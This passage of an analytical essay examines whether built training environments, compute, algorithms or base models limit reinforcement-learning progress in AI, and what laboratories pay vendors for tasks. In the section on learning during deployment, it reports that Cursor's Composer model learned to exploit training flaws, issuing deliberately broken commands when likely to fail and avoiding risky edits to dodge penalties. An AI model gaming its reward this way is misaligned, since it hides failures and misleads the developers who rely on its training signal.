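Better environments could explain some of this, but so could several other changes around the same time. When Greenblatt revised his views in 2026, he expected faster progress that year than in 2025, partly because of a large increase in training compute, probably mostly for pretraining, and better scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and organises long jobs. He did not list better environments among his main reasons. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests that the jump at Mythos might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not sustain.

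The growth of reinforcement learning itself may also explain the faster trend. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 article on that trend, predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending. The effect of this growth is hard to separate from the effect of environments, because a company that spends more compute on reinforcement learning usually needs more tasks too.

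AI may also be speeding up the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's assessment as finding that progress at Anthropic first sped up for a mix of reasons, but that automation probably explains the large majority of its continued speed. Automated research can include building environments, so the two explanations overlap. The public can't check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

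The kinds of work that improved are consistent with gains from better environments, but they don't rule out other causes. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remained weaker at work requiring judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. We would expect this pattern if training on automatically graded tasks had produced the gains. But Greenblatt points out that easy checking both gives companies a reward for training and lets a finished model write tests for its own work and fix mistakes until the tests pass. A better base model or better scaffolding could therefore also produce its largest gains on such tasks.

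A direct test would be to train the same base model on older and newer environments with equal computing power. Without that comparison, the speed-up is evidence against Greenblatt's forecast of the rate of progress, but not necessarily against his view of environments. If environments had accounted for a third of the progress he expected, they would have had to start improving more than two and a half times as fast to explain the shorter doubling time on their own.

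## The view that compute, algorithms or the base model set the limit

A company can improve a model without building more environments by buying more computing power, using a better training method or starting from a stronger base model. Some researchers think one of these sets the limit on reinforcement learning. Others point out that a model can learn little from a pass-or-fail score, however many tasks there are.

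### When reinforcement learning stops being cheap

Early reasoning models used so little compute for reinforcement learning that companies could multiply it many times at almost no extra cost. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, from May 2025, OpenAI trained o3 with ten times as much of this compute as o1 and released it four months later. At that pace, compute for reinforcement learning would grow a thousandfold in a year, while total compute for the largest training runs was growing only about fourfold. If it started from a thousandth of the total, reinforcement learning compute would catch up in about 15 months. After that it could grow only as fast as the total, and Epoch AI thought progress in reasoning might slow too.

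Estimates of how much compute reinforcement learning uses relative to pretraining vary. Epoch AI put the figure for DeepSeek-R1 at about 20%, using the same estimate of 6 × 10^23 FLOP that looks too high given DeepSeek's own chip hours. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives 3.75% for R1-Zero, the version that DeepSeek trained without human-written solutions. A chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that reinforcement learning had used about as much compute as pretraining, as the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord notes in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025). He guessed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind, but companies rarely publish the split.

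Once the two stages are equal, a further tenfold increase costs far more:

| Reinforcement learning compute, relative to pretraining | Increase in total training compute |
|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 1.09 times |
| From 10% to 100% | 1.8 times |
| From 1 times to 10 times | 5.5 times |
| From 10 times to 100 times | 9.2 times |

Ord also thinks reinforcement learning gives poor returns on compute. In OpenAI's charts for o1, letting the model use 100 times as much compute to answer each question raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. He combined this with other estimates and concluded that matching the gain from one GPT generation to the next, which took about 100 times as much pretraining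 compute, would take a million times as much compute for reinforcement learning. He expected perhaps one more tenfold increase and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on scaling reinforcement learning are thin, and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast. The slowdown has not appeared in public scores. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 a year for non-reasoning models. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 that month, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 about two years later, close to the 14-point-a-year trend. But companies were also improving their base models, methods and tasks, so Ord could still be right about the returns to compute alone.

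Ord's curves also can't show that the limit is compute rather than tasks. OpenAI did not publish which tasks it used. If it trained mostly on a fixed collection, some of the poor return may have come from tasks the model had already mastered. Epoch AI itself named a shortage of suitable problems as one reason scaling could stall.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained small language models on human chess games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A formula they fitted to the results predicts that the best share for reinforcement learning rises from about 20% of total compute for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. If large models behave similarly, which nobody has shown, companies should increase compute for both stages together, and using ten times as much for reinforcement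 learning as for pretraining would be a mistake, whatever the supply of tasks.

### At most one bit per attempt

Ord makes his other argument in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, where he compares how much information a model can learn from each token in the two kinds of training.

In pretraining, picking one token out of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information, but the model can soon predict much of the text, so Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits for most of pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model may write thousands of tokens before it gets a single score. The information in a pass-or-fail score depends on the pass rate p:

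bits per rollout = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is 1 bit at a pass rate of 50% and less at any other rate, because an expected result carries less news. Ord took 10,000 tokens as a reasonable length for a rollout in the period of o1, and a million for software tasks that take a person an hour or two. Dividing by the length gives the bits per token:

| Length of rollout | Pass rate | Bits per rollout | Bits per token | Pretraining provides |
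|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 50% | 1 | 0.0001 | 30,000 times as much |
| 10,000 tokens | 2% | 0.14 | 0.000014 | 210,000 times as much |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 50% | 1 | 0.000001 | 3 million times as much |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 2% | 0.14 | 0.00000014 | 21 million times as much |

DeepSeek's run of 10,400 steps had 512 rollouts per step, so its scores contained at most 5.3 million bits in total, or two thirds of a megabyte. At 3 bits per token, the pretraining text contained about 5.5 terabytes. Yet this run raised the model's AIME score fivefold, so a count of bits is a poor guide to how much a model improves. Ord acknowledges this, noting that it is nearly always useful to know whether an attempt worked but hardly ever useful to know the exact wording of a hasty web comment.

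Trainers can also get more out of their scores. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, describes training in which a coding attempt earned credit for the share of tests it passed, instead of all or nothing. Even pass-or-fail scores can identify the step that mattered when the training program compares hundreds of attempts, although a single score can't. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* by Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), GRPO reinforces a habit, such as a shortcut that the model sometimes takes, if it is more common in successful rollouts than in failed ones on the same task, and suppresses it if it is more common in failures.

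Ord's best guess is that the lack of information limits how many things models learn more than how well they learn them. DeepMind's early game-playing systems became superhuman at single Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that no developer chose, while reinforcement learning mostly improves the ones developers pick. If he is right, companies would need environments for each kind of work they care about, which is close to the view that environments are scarce. Long tasks would also be less attractive than Mechanize hopes, because a month-long software project with a pass-or-fail verifier gives the model at most one bit of information. It would need credit for partial progress.

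### Training recipes and idle chips

The largest public study of training methods is Khatri and colleagues', which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 others from the same collection. The pass rate R followed an S-shaped curve as compute C increased:

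R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. B was about 2 for Khatri and colleagues' best recipe. With that value, a run gets 90% of the possible gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times. They fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, and it correctly predicted the second half.

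Of the choices that moved the ceiling, doing the final layer's arithmetic in 32-bit numbers had the largest effect, raising it from 0.52 to 0.61. The chips that generate rollouts and the chips that update the model run different software, which gives slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update depends on the ratio between those probabilities, and the 32-bit arithmetic reduced the mismatch. Newer update formulas, larger batches, longer rollouts and a bigger model also raised the ceiling. The bigger model, Llama 4 Scout, uses 17 billion of its parameters for each token, and it outperformed the smaller one while using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

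Other choices mainly changed the speed, including how to average the update over tokens and whether to divide advantages by the standard deviation of the group or of the whole batch. Using 8, 16, 24 or 32 rollouts per problem made almost no difference when the total number of rollouts stayed the same. Choices that affect the ceiling are hard to separate from those that affect speed, though. When Khatri and colleagues removed one improvement at a time from their finished recipe, the ceiling barely moved, and most of the difference was in speed.

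Long rollouts also waste compute, because they don't all finish together. Suppose 16 chips each handle one rollout, 15 of them finish in ten minutes and the last takes an hour. If the update has to wait for all 16, the chips sit idle 78% of the time on average. A method called PipelineRL keeps generating new rollouts while the model updates, and sends the new weights to the generating chips as soon as they are ready. In the same study, it reached about the same ceiling as the usual method, but much faster. Environments make the idle time worse, since a model that runs programs or browses websites also has to wait for them to respond.

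A better training method can also restart progress when a model seems to have run out of useful tasks. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours. The method penalised the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself, which eventually held back learning. When scores stalled or fell, the developers replaced the reference copy with a recent version of the model, and progress resumed. The first reset changed nothing else, so a lack of new tasks had not caused the stall before it.

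In a later post, *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, NVIDIA reports that it still "hit a wall" after thousands of training steps. This time it remedied the problem by using many more rollouts per task. NVIDIA reports that this nearly doubled the number of rollouts generated per second, from 36.5 to 72.4 on 64 chips. The share of tasks left after filtering out uninformative groups of rollouts rose from 41% to 62%, as expected with larger groups.

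Other improvements came from new methods, not larger runs. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's lead over GPT-4o to an algorithmic innovation rather than to much more training compute. But that innovation was reasoning training, which needs tasks with checkable answers and so increased demand for them.

### What the base model could already do

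The most disputed claim is that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at things its base model could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many tries at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries.

Training can improve pass@1 and harm pass@256. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is 2%, but with 256 tries it would solve about 99 of the 100. Training then produces a model that always solves 60 of the problems and never solves the other 40, so its pass@1 and pass@256 are both 60%. Nearly every user would prefer the trained model, although it solves fewer problems with 256 tries.

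Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and problems with images. Trained models solved more problems with one try, but base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained counterpart by about nine percentage points at 128 tries. In one of their own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

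Lucky guesses don't explain much of this. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns that a model with enough tries can reach the right answer by chance, especially when few answers are possible. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in one set, and found at least one sound solution from the base model for 24 of 25 problems. They also found that distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger model's solutions, extended the range of problems the model could solve. They left open whether much longer training, or training in environments where the model acts over many turns, would do the same.

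Several later results support them. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 publicly released models with the models they started from, all of which already reasoned at length. Most of the gain came from finishing within the token limit or from being right more consistently. Problems that only the trained model could solve added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets. Yang counted a problem as beyond the starting model after only eight wrong answers, which should have made new abilities look more common than they were. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after training, and reports that its base model solved all of them within 64 tries.

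The first reply was NVIDIA's ProRL, which trained models for much longer. NVIDIA says this expanded what models could solve, at least until progress stalled. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that a falling pass@256 can hide real gains because it shows only the net loss. In its experiments, training made the model able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in 256 tries, but too much training made it unable to solve others.

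The clearest counterexample comes from an artificial language in which researchers can check every step. Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained a model on simple rewriting rules, such as "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a". They then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the right symbol within 256 tokens, which was too few to apply the rules one at a time on the harder problems. At the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 tries. After reinforcement learning, the model reliably solved such problems within 16 tries, because it had learned to combine rules and turn "bae" straight into "a". Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, showed a similar effect on logic circuits. The shortcuts appeared only if pretraining had taught the model to chain the simple rules, so the base model mattered here too.

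There is less evidence on environments with many steps. After training on search tasks, the model in *KARL* (2026) did better with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen. Sixteen attempts may be too few to show whether the base model would catch up, since base models in Yue and colleagues' tests often needed tens or hundreds.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, help explain why the studies disagree. They gave models 1,024 tries at each problem (pass@1024) and found that training on mathematics increased the share of problems solved on some tests and reduced it on others. The largest gains came where the base model rarely succeeded. On one planning puzzle, the share solved rose from 34% to 51%. They also proved that such gains can occur without any new strategy, if training makes a rare but useful one more common, so a higher pass@1024 doesn't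 prove that a model has learned something new.

For someone buying environments, where a skill comes from matters less than whether training can make it reliable. A model that solves a task one time in a thousand is useless for most work, so raising its success rate to one in two is a large gain even if the base model could already find the solution. The base model determines which tasks produce any successes to learn from. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that models with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k afterwards. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, models that predicted human games better in pretraining scored higher after reinforcement learning, and models that had seen more games also improved faster. A language model with a billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics.

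A stronger base model can therefore make more of the existing tasks usable for training, because it can sometimes solve hard tasks that a weaker model would always fail. But if Kourabi and Patel are right that OpenAI made 18 months of progress using GPT-4o as its base model, the base model was not the limit during those months.

### Adding compute or adding tasks

Holding the tasks fixed and adding compute can help separate these explanations. If compute is the limit, scores should keep rising. In Khatri and colleagues' study, extra compute meant more passes over the same problems, and the gains shrank as scores approached a ceiling. However, higher-precision arithmetic and a larger model each raised that ceiling without any new problems. So although a flat curve shows that more of the same training won't help much, it doesn't show that a shortage of tasks is the cause.

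The opposite experiment is to hold compute fixed and add tasks, so the model practises each task less. If the model then does better on work outside its training set, the supply of tasks was limiting it. Cheng and colleagues ran a similar experiment, training one model on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 in coding, for the same number of steps. The extra problems improved coding but did not raise scores in every area. When both runs continued to nearly twice the compute, the scores of the model with more tasks levelled off, while those of the mathematics-only model kept rising roughly in line with the logarithm of compute. Because the added problems were in a different subject, the experiment can't show what more tasks of the same kind would do. A proper test would vary the number of environments while keeping the base model, training method and compute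 the same.

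## The view that hand-built environments are a symptom of weak learning

Some critics see a weakness in any model that needs training on a kind of work before it can do it well. People learn much of a job by doing it, so if AI companies have to pay experts to build practice tasks for every program and profession, their models probably lack something that people have. On this view, more environments will add skills one at a time, at a high price, without producing general ability.

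### The comparison with expert systems

The AI researcher Beren Millidge made this case in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Forecasters often divide AI progress into growth in computing power and "algorithmic progress", which covers everything else. Millidge thinks much of this algorithmic progress comes from better data. His main example is Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training setup as the older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from random web pages, while Qwen3's training included vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resembled what developers test.

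In the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, programmers wrote down specialists' knowledge as explicit rules. Millidge sees the present industry as a larger version of this. Experts now supply worked examples and help build environments, and training transfers their knowledge to a model. He takes the effort this requires as a sign that models still lack "the critical core of learning". He expects that covering every human skill this way would be extremely slow and expensive, and he doubts that it would suddenly lead to superintelligence. He bases the argument on experience in the field, without detailed evidence, and it moved his expected date for human-level AI only slightly later.

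Millidge proposes training both a 2022 and a 2025 architecture on both 2022 and 2025 data, with equal compute, to see where the gains come from. He would bet heavily that they come from the data. Even if he were right, the result wouldn't show that the learner is weak, because a good learner also does better with better teaching material. The analogy to expert systems is also imperfect, because practice on one task can improve a neural network's performance on others, whereas a rule in an expert system did nothing for cases outside it.

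### Skills that are hard to train in advance

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Douglas, argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that if models will soon learn on the job, it is pointless to spend so much on building skills into them beforehand. If they won't, he argues, then AI that can do nearly all office work is not close.

Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist talked about deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks this misses why people are useful. A new employee just learns to read slides the way that laboratory prepares them, and then learns its next small task, but nobody will build a separate training pipeline for each.

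One reply to this view is that a company can train a skill once and copy it to every user. Patel agrees that this makes sense for common tools such as browsers and terminals, but he thinks people underestimate how much of most jobs is specific to one employer.

Another reply is that today's training only has to produce an automated AI researcher, which can then invent a better way to learn. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that has defeated people for decades. That objection is weaker than it looked in 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits that model with helping to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, so a model can contribute to hard research without learning as a child does. Patel also points out that an automated researcher doesn't need to make consultants' slides. He takes the effort companies spend on such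 skills as a sign that they expect poor generalisation, but they may simply want to sell those skills in the meantime.

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Patel adds that a skill must be not only easy to check but also "grindable", meaning that many copies of a model can attempt the same task from the same starting point. He suggests this is one reason why computer use, in his view, has progressed more slowly than coding, even though a program can tell whether an order went through. A thousand agents can each get an identical copy of a code repository, but Amazon would block them if they all practised the same checkout on its real website. Developers can build a copy of a shop, but nobody can rerun an election or a court case a thousand times to find out which decision mattered. A model would have to learn skills like these from few examples.

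### Sutton's objection to simulated experience

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding reinforcement learning, objects to any separation between training and use. "All learning is continual," he says in the 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* from the investment firm Sequoia Capital. He wants agents that keep learning from what happens when they act, and has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build them.

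In the same interview he called the industry's turn to synthetic data "a big mistake", the technology news site The Next Web reports. He argues from what he calls the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is always far more complicated than any agent's model of it. Every simulation therefore leaves things out, and he thinks other people's minds cannot be simulated at all. He also objects that someone has to decide what data to generate, which brings back the human judgement he warned against in his essay *The Bitter Lesson*.

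A built environment is also a simulation whose contents someone chose, so both objections should apply to it. Mechanize's founders draw the opposite conclusion from the bitter lesson. They argue that thousands of environments would let a general method use more data and compute. The lesson doesn't settle whether a hand-built collection of tasks counts as data or as design.

How much a simulation leaves out depends on the kind of work being simulated. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its Composer model in simulated coding environments and says this has worked very well. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that the user is the hardest part to simulate, much harder than the computer. That difficulty supports Sutton's point about minds, but Composer's training also shows that an incomplete simulation can teach a valuable skill.

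### The weak step

Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People learn much of what a job requires by doing it.
2. AI companies build training tasks for individual skills because their models can't learn those skills well enough on the job.
3. Current models therefore lack a way of learning that people have.
4. Training on more tasks will not supply it.
5. Each new skill will therefore keep needing its own tasks, and AI made this way will not soon be able to do most jobs.

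The argument is weak where it claims that more tasks won't help, because its earlier steps don't support that. A model may need separate tasks for each skill because it has trained on too few environments, and training on ten times as many could make it a fast learner. Patel himself wrote in June 2026 that how far this training generalises is "an open empirical question".

The comparison with people also understates how much training people need. Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, points out that many employees lose their employer money for years and that doctors train for a decade or more. He accepts an estimate that people spend one hour learning for every two hours working, with more than half of that learning done away from the job. The estimate came from an AI model, so it is only a rough guide.

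Companies also have reasons other than poor learning to freeze their models. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* notes that if every user's feedback changed the weights, malicious users could teach a model to be racist. Updating the weights can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist quoted in the article, warns that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid for a model that keeps changing. A company might therefore prefer to train skills in advance even if its models could pick them up later.

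Greenblatt accepts that models learn worse than people but thinks the difference is one of degree. In a reply to an earlier essay by Patel, which Mowshowitz quotes, he guesses that people learn on the job mainly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, much as reinforcement learning does. Models are worse at judging their own work and get less out of each example, but they are improving at both. If he is right, there may be no missing "core" to discover.

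### Breadth as a route to fast learning

Patel put the argument to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in a February 2026 interview titled *Dario Amodei*. Amodei answered that Anthropic doesn't build environments to teach every possible skill. He compared the environments to pretraining text. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of writing, while GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of web pages and began to generalise. Given a list of house sizes and prices it had never seen, GPT-2 could continue the pattern. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is on the same path, from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. This resembles Mechanize's comparison with GPT-3.

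Models can also learn from the text in their context window, the material they are currently working with, without changing their weights. Amodei calls this a weaker and shorter-term version of learning on the job. A million tokens of context would take a person days or weeks to read. Amodei says Anthropic's engineers seldom complain that its coding model is new to the company, because it can read the whole codebase. Patel replies that few other jobs leave such a complete written record.

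Long contexts take a lot of memory, though. Patel calculates that Llama 3 70B stores about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context. A million tokens therefore take up 320 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the model's weights, and each user needs a separate store. Newer designs compress this data. In pretraining, the weights have room for only about 0.075 bits per token of text, roughly 35 million times less. This may help to explain why models learn much more from each example in context than from each example in training.

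The best evidence for Amodei's view is models' progress on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games. A model gets no instructions and has to explore to work out the rules and the goal, then reach that goal, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder. Later that year, Claude Opus 5 raised the record from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% to 30.2%. GPT-6 Astra then scored 99.9%, and OpenAI reports that it beat the human baseline for efficient use of actions on 96% of levels. ARC Prize's *Results* shows that by November, models from three companies had scored above 97%.

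The best models can now learn a new game in about as few moves as people. This is hard to reconcile with a strong claim that current methods can't produce fast learners. It is weaker evidence that environments caused the improvement, because the companies also changed their base models and used more compute, and 25 of the games were public, so developers could have practised on similar ones. ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger reasoning. Skill at other tasks doesn't guarantee this ability. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 82% on the older ARC-AGI-2 but under 3% on these games. A game also gives clear feedback within minutes, while an employee may wait months to learn whether a decision was right.

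### When an expensive method pays

Even if every skill needs its own tasks, building them may be worth the money. Suppose a skill takes 10,000 tasks at $1,000 each, or $10 million. Employers pay $6 billion a year for an occupation of 100,000 people earning $60,000 each, so the tasks would cost less than 0.2% of one year's pay. A company could build tasks for one large occupation after another, and every copy of the model could use the skills it learned.

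By contrast, if five people at that salary spend a tenth of their time on the biologist's slides, the work costs $30,000 a year. Even a hundred tasks would cost $100,000 and take more than three years to pay off, and the laboratory might change its method before then. The economic disagreement is therefore about how much work is specific to one employer rather than common to many. Patel thinks that share is large but does not estimate it.

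### Learning during deployment

If Millidge and Patel are right, training a model for a new occupation should take about as many tasks as the last one did, and models should improve much less on work that their training didn't cover. If broad training produces fast learners, each new occupation should take fewer tasks than the last. The clearest evidence against their view would be a model that became good at an unfamiliar job after some weeks of ordinary feedback, with little or no training built for that job.

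Deployment already provides some training data. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with Composer, turns the users' reactions into rewards and updates the model, releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison with live users, Jackson and colleagues found that the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and that dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Composer also learned to exploit flaws in the training. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid commands, so the model learned to issue a broken command when it was likely to fail at a task. At another point, it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written.

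These gains are small and depend on a huge number of users teaching the model the same thing, which is unlike a new employee learning how one office works. According to Patel, Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, learns from more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor reported that an earlier update made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%, so the model had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion.

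Learning from written notes takes far fewer examples. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) left model weights unchanged and gave the models a memory in which to record lessons after each attempt. The models handled 97 simulated banking requests, four times each, and could search about 700 policy documents. When Mistral Large, an open-weights model, was told only whether each attempt had succeeded, it succeeded 1.6 times as often as it did without memory. When it was shown the correct actions after a failure, it succeeded 2.6 times as often. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 24.8% to 39.7% when shown the correct actions.

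However, the models were given the same 97 requests again, so a note could contain much of the answer to the next attempt. Even so, corrections helped Mistral Large solve only 22 of the 84 requests it had never solved without memory. A better test of learning a job would measure whether notes from some requests help with different ones. Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system.

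In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) instead updated the model's weights during deployment, reusing stored attempts to learn more from each one. Their method did better on later tasks and forgot less than a model that kept its experience in context, but they tested it on only one adversarial task.

Patel suggests ways to turn one user's sessions into lasting skill. After a long session, a company could train the model to predict without the session's context what it had predicted with it, which would need no verifier. More speculatively, a model could build simulations of a user's work and practise in them, so people would no longer have to make its training environments. He imagines that by the end of 2027 agents might work beside people for a week at a time and keep what they learned. But he expects today's training in built environments to make those agents competent enough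 to start gaining real experience. This softens the dilemma he posed six months earlier, because the environments were not pointless if learning on the job depends on such training.

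## What laboratories pay for environments and who builds them

AI companies currently pay people to build practice tasks for their models, though they may come to rely more on what the models learn in use. The prices partly indicate how scarce good tasks are. Because contracts are confidential, the public figures come from interviews, leaked documents, vendors and market analysts. Several of these sources benefit when laboratories buy more.

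### Prices at the start of 2026

The most detailed prices are in Barber and Denain's January 2026 study. They held calls with nine people and got written answers from nine others. The 18 worked at environment startups, leading laboratories and "neolabs", which are newer, smaller companies that also train models.

| What the laboratory buys | Price | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000 | Several interviewees |
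| One especially complex software task | $20,000, but rarely | A startup founder |
| A simple copy of a website | About $20,000 | SemiAnalysis |
| A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | One interviewee |
| A contract with one vendor | Often six or seven figures a quarter | Founders and a neolab researcher |
| Exclusive use | Four to five times the non-exclusive price | Two founders |

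A laboratory that buys a copy of a program also needs tasks to go with it. If it buys 200 tasks at $1,000 each, the tasks cost $200,000. A simple website copy adds $20,000, or $100 per task. A copy of Slack adds $300,000, or $1,500 per task, which is more than the tasks themselves.

Kourabi and Patel say laboratories outsource much of this copying because it is slow, routine software engineering. The quality of the copies varies a lot. One laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that most people have an AI hastily build a buggy website that is useless for training.

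The study is small and its interviewees are anonymous. Several of the prices come from only one or two people, and startup founders benefit if buyers see $2,000 as a normal price. The study gives price ranges without saying how many tasks sell at each price, so readers can't calculate an average. If nine tasks in ten sold for $300 and the tenth for $2,000, for example, the average would be $470. Barber and Denain expected the market to look quite different within a year.

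The exclusivity premium could reflect the number of likely customers and be only weak evidence of how much laboratories value secrecy. A vendor who sells a task exclusively to one laboratory gives up sales to the others. If four or five laboratories would otherwise have bought it, the vendor needs four or five times the price to earn the same revenue. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, instead takes the premium as a sign of how much laboratories value data that their rivals lack.

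### Mid-2026 prices and Mechanize's forecast

Six months later, Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) reported higher prices in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, writing that leading laboratories will pay over $5,000 for a single decent coding task. They also report that Mechanize pays its software engineers $400,000 or more a year and expects each to make one good task a week. Over 50 working weeks a year, each task costs at least $8,000 in labour, twice what the same week would cost at $100 an hour. At that rate, the 310,000 month-long tasks in Mechanize's plan would cost about $2.5 billion in labour.

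Tasks cost this much partly because models have improved, so a task hard enough to be useful takes longer to make. Kan and colleagues say expert contractors now spend most of their time making tasks harder.

In August 2025, Mechanize's founders predicted that within about a year laboratories would be spending a few thousand dollars per task on their flagship models. Five months later, Barber and Denain reported a range that went up to $2,000 but was mostly lower. Eleven months after the prediction, Kan and colleagues reported $5,000, which is more than the forecast required. The forecast therefore looks right for good coding tasks.

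Mechanize's price forecast may still be wrong for the average task. For example, a laboratory that buys one task in ten at $5,000 and the rest at $500 pays $950 on average. Kan and colleagues also describe what laboratories are willing to pay for coding tasks, which are probably among the most expensive. Even if the forecast is correct, the reasoning behind it may not be. Mechanize expected prices to rise because each task would use more computing power, but they could have risen because harder tasks take longer to make.

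SemiAnalysis, which published the July article, sells market research on the AI industry. Kan discloses that his roommate is Sholto Douglas, the Anthropic researcher who invested in Mechanize. The $5,000 figure may still be right, but it comes from people close to the sellers.

Mechanize's revenue, which Kan and colleagues put at around $100 million a year, suggests that some tasks earn far more than $5,000. If each of the company's roughly 35 staff made 50 tasks a year, it would produce 1,750 tasks and need to earn about $57,000 from each, or about $14,000 per sale if it sold every task to four laboratories. Alternatively, Mechanize may have grown since it gave its staff numbers, its engineers may make more than one task a week, or the revenue figure may be too high.

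A laboratory can get a useful amount of training data for a few million dollars. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* describes how specialists at Mercor, the largest vendor in the public figures, prepared 1,928 tasks to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The model's success rate on a separate set of 480 tasks rose from 16% to 27%. The training tasks would have cost between $0.4 million and $3.9 million at $200 to $2,000 each, or $9.6 million at $5,000 each. Mercor published the result in a guide to its own training work, so it had an incentive to choose a favourable example.

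### The contractors

Mercor began in 2023 as a recruitment company that used AI interviews to match engineers with employers. It changed its business because so many AI developers asked it for specialists to produce training data. It now recruits lawyers, doctors, bankers and programmers for this work and pays them by the hour.

Mercor's experts logged 2,517,000 hours in the second quarter of 2026, according to Kan and colleagues. That equals about 4,800 people working 40 hours a week. Mercor says around 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature on these workers from 凤凰网. If that was true throughout the quarter, they averaged about six and a half hours a week each.

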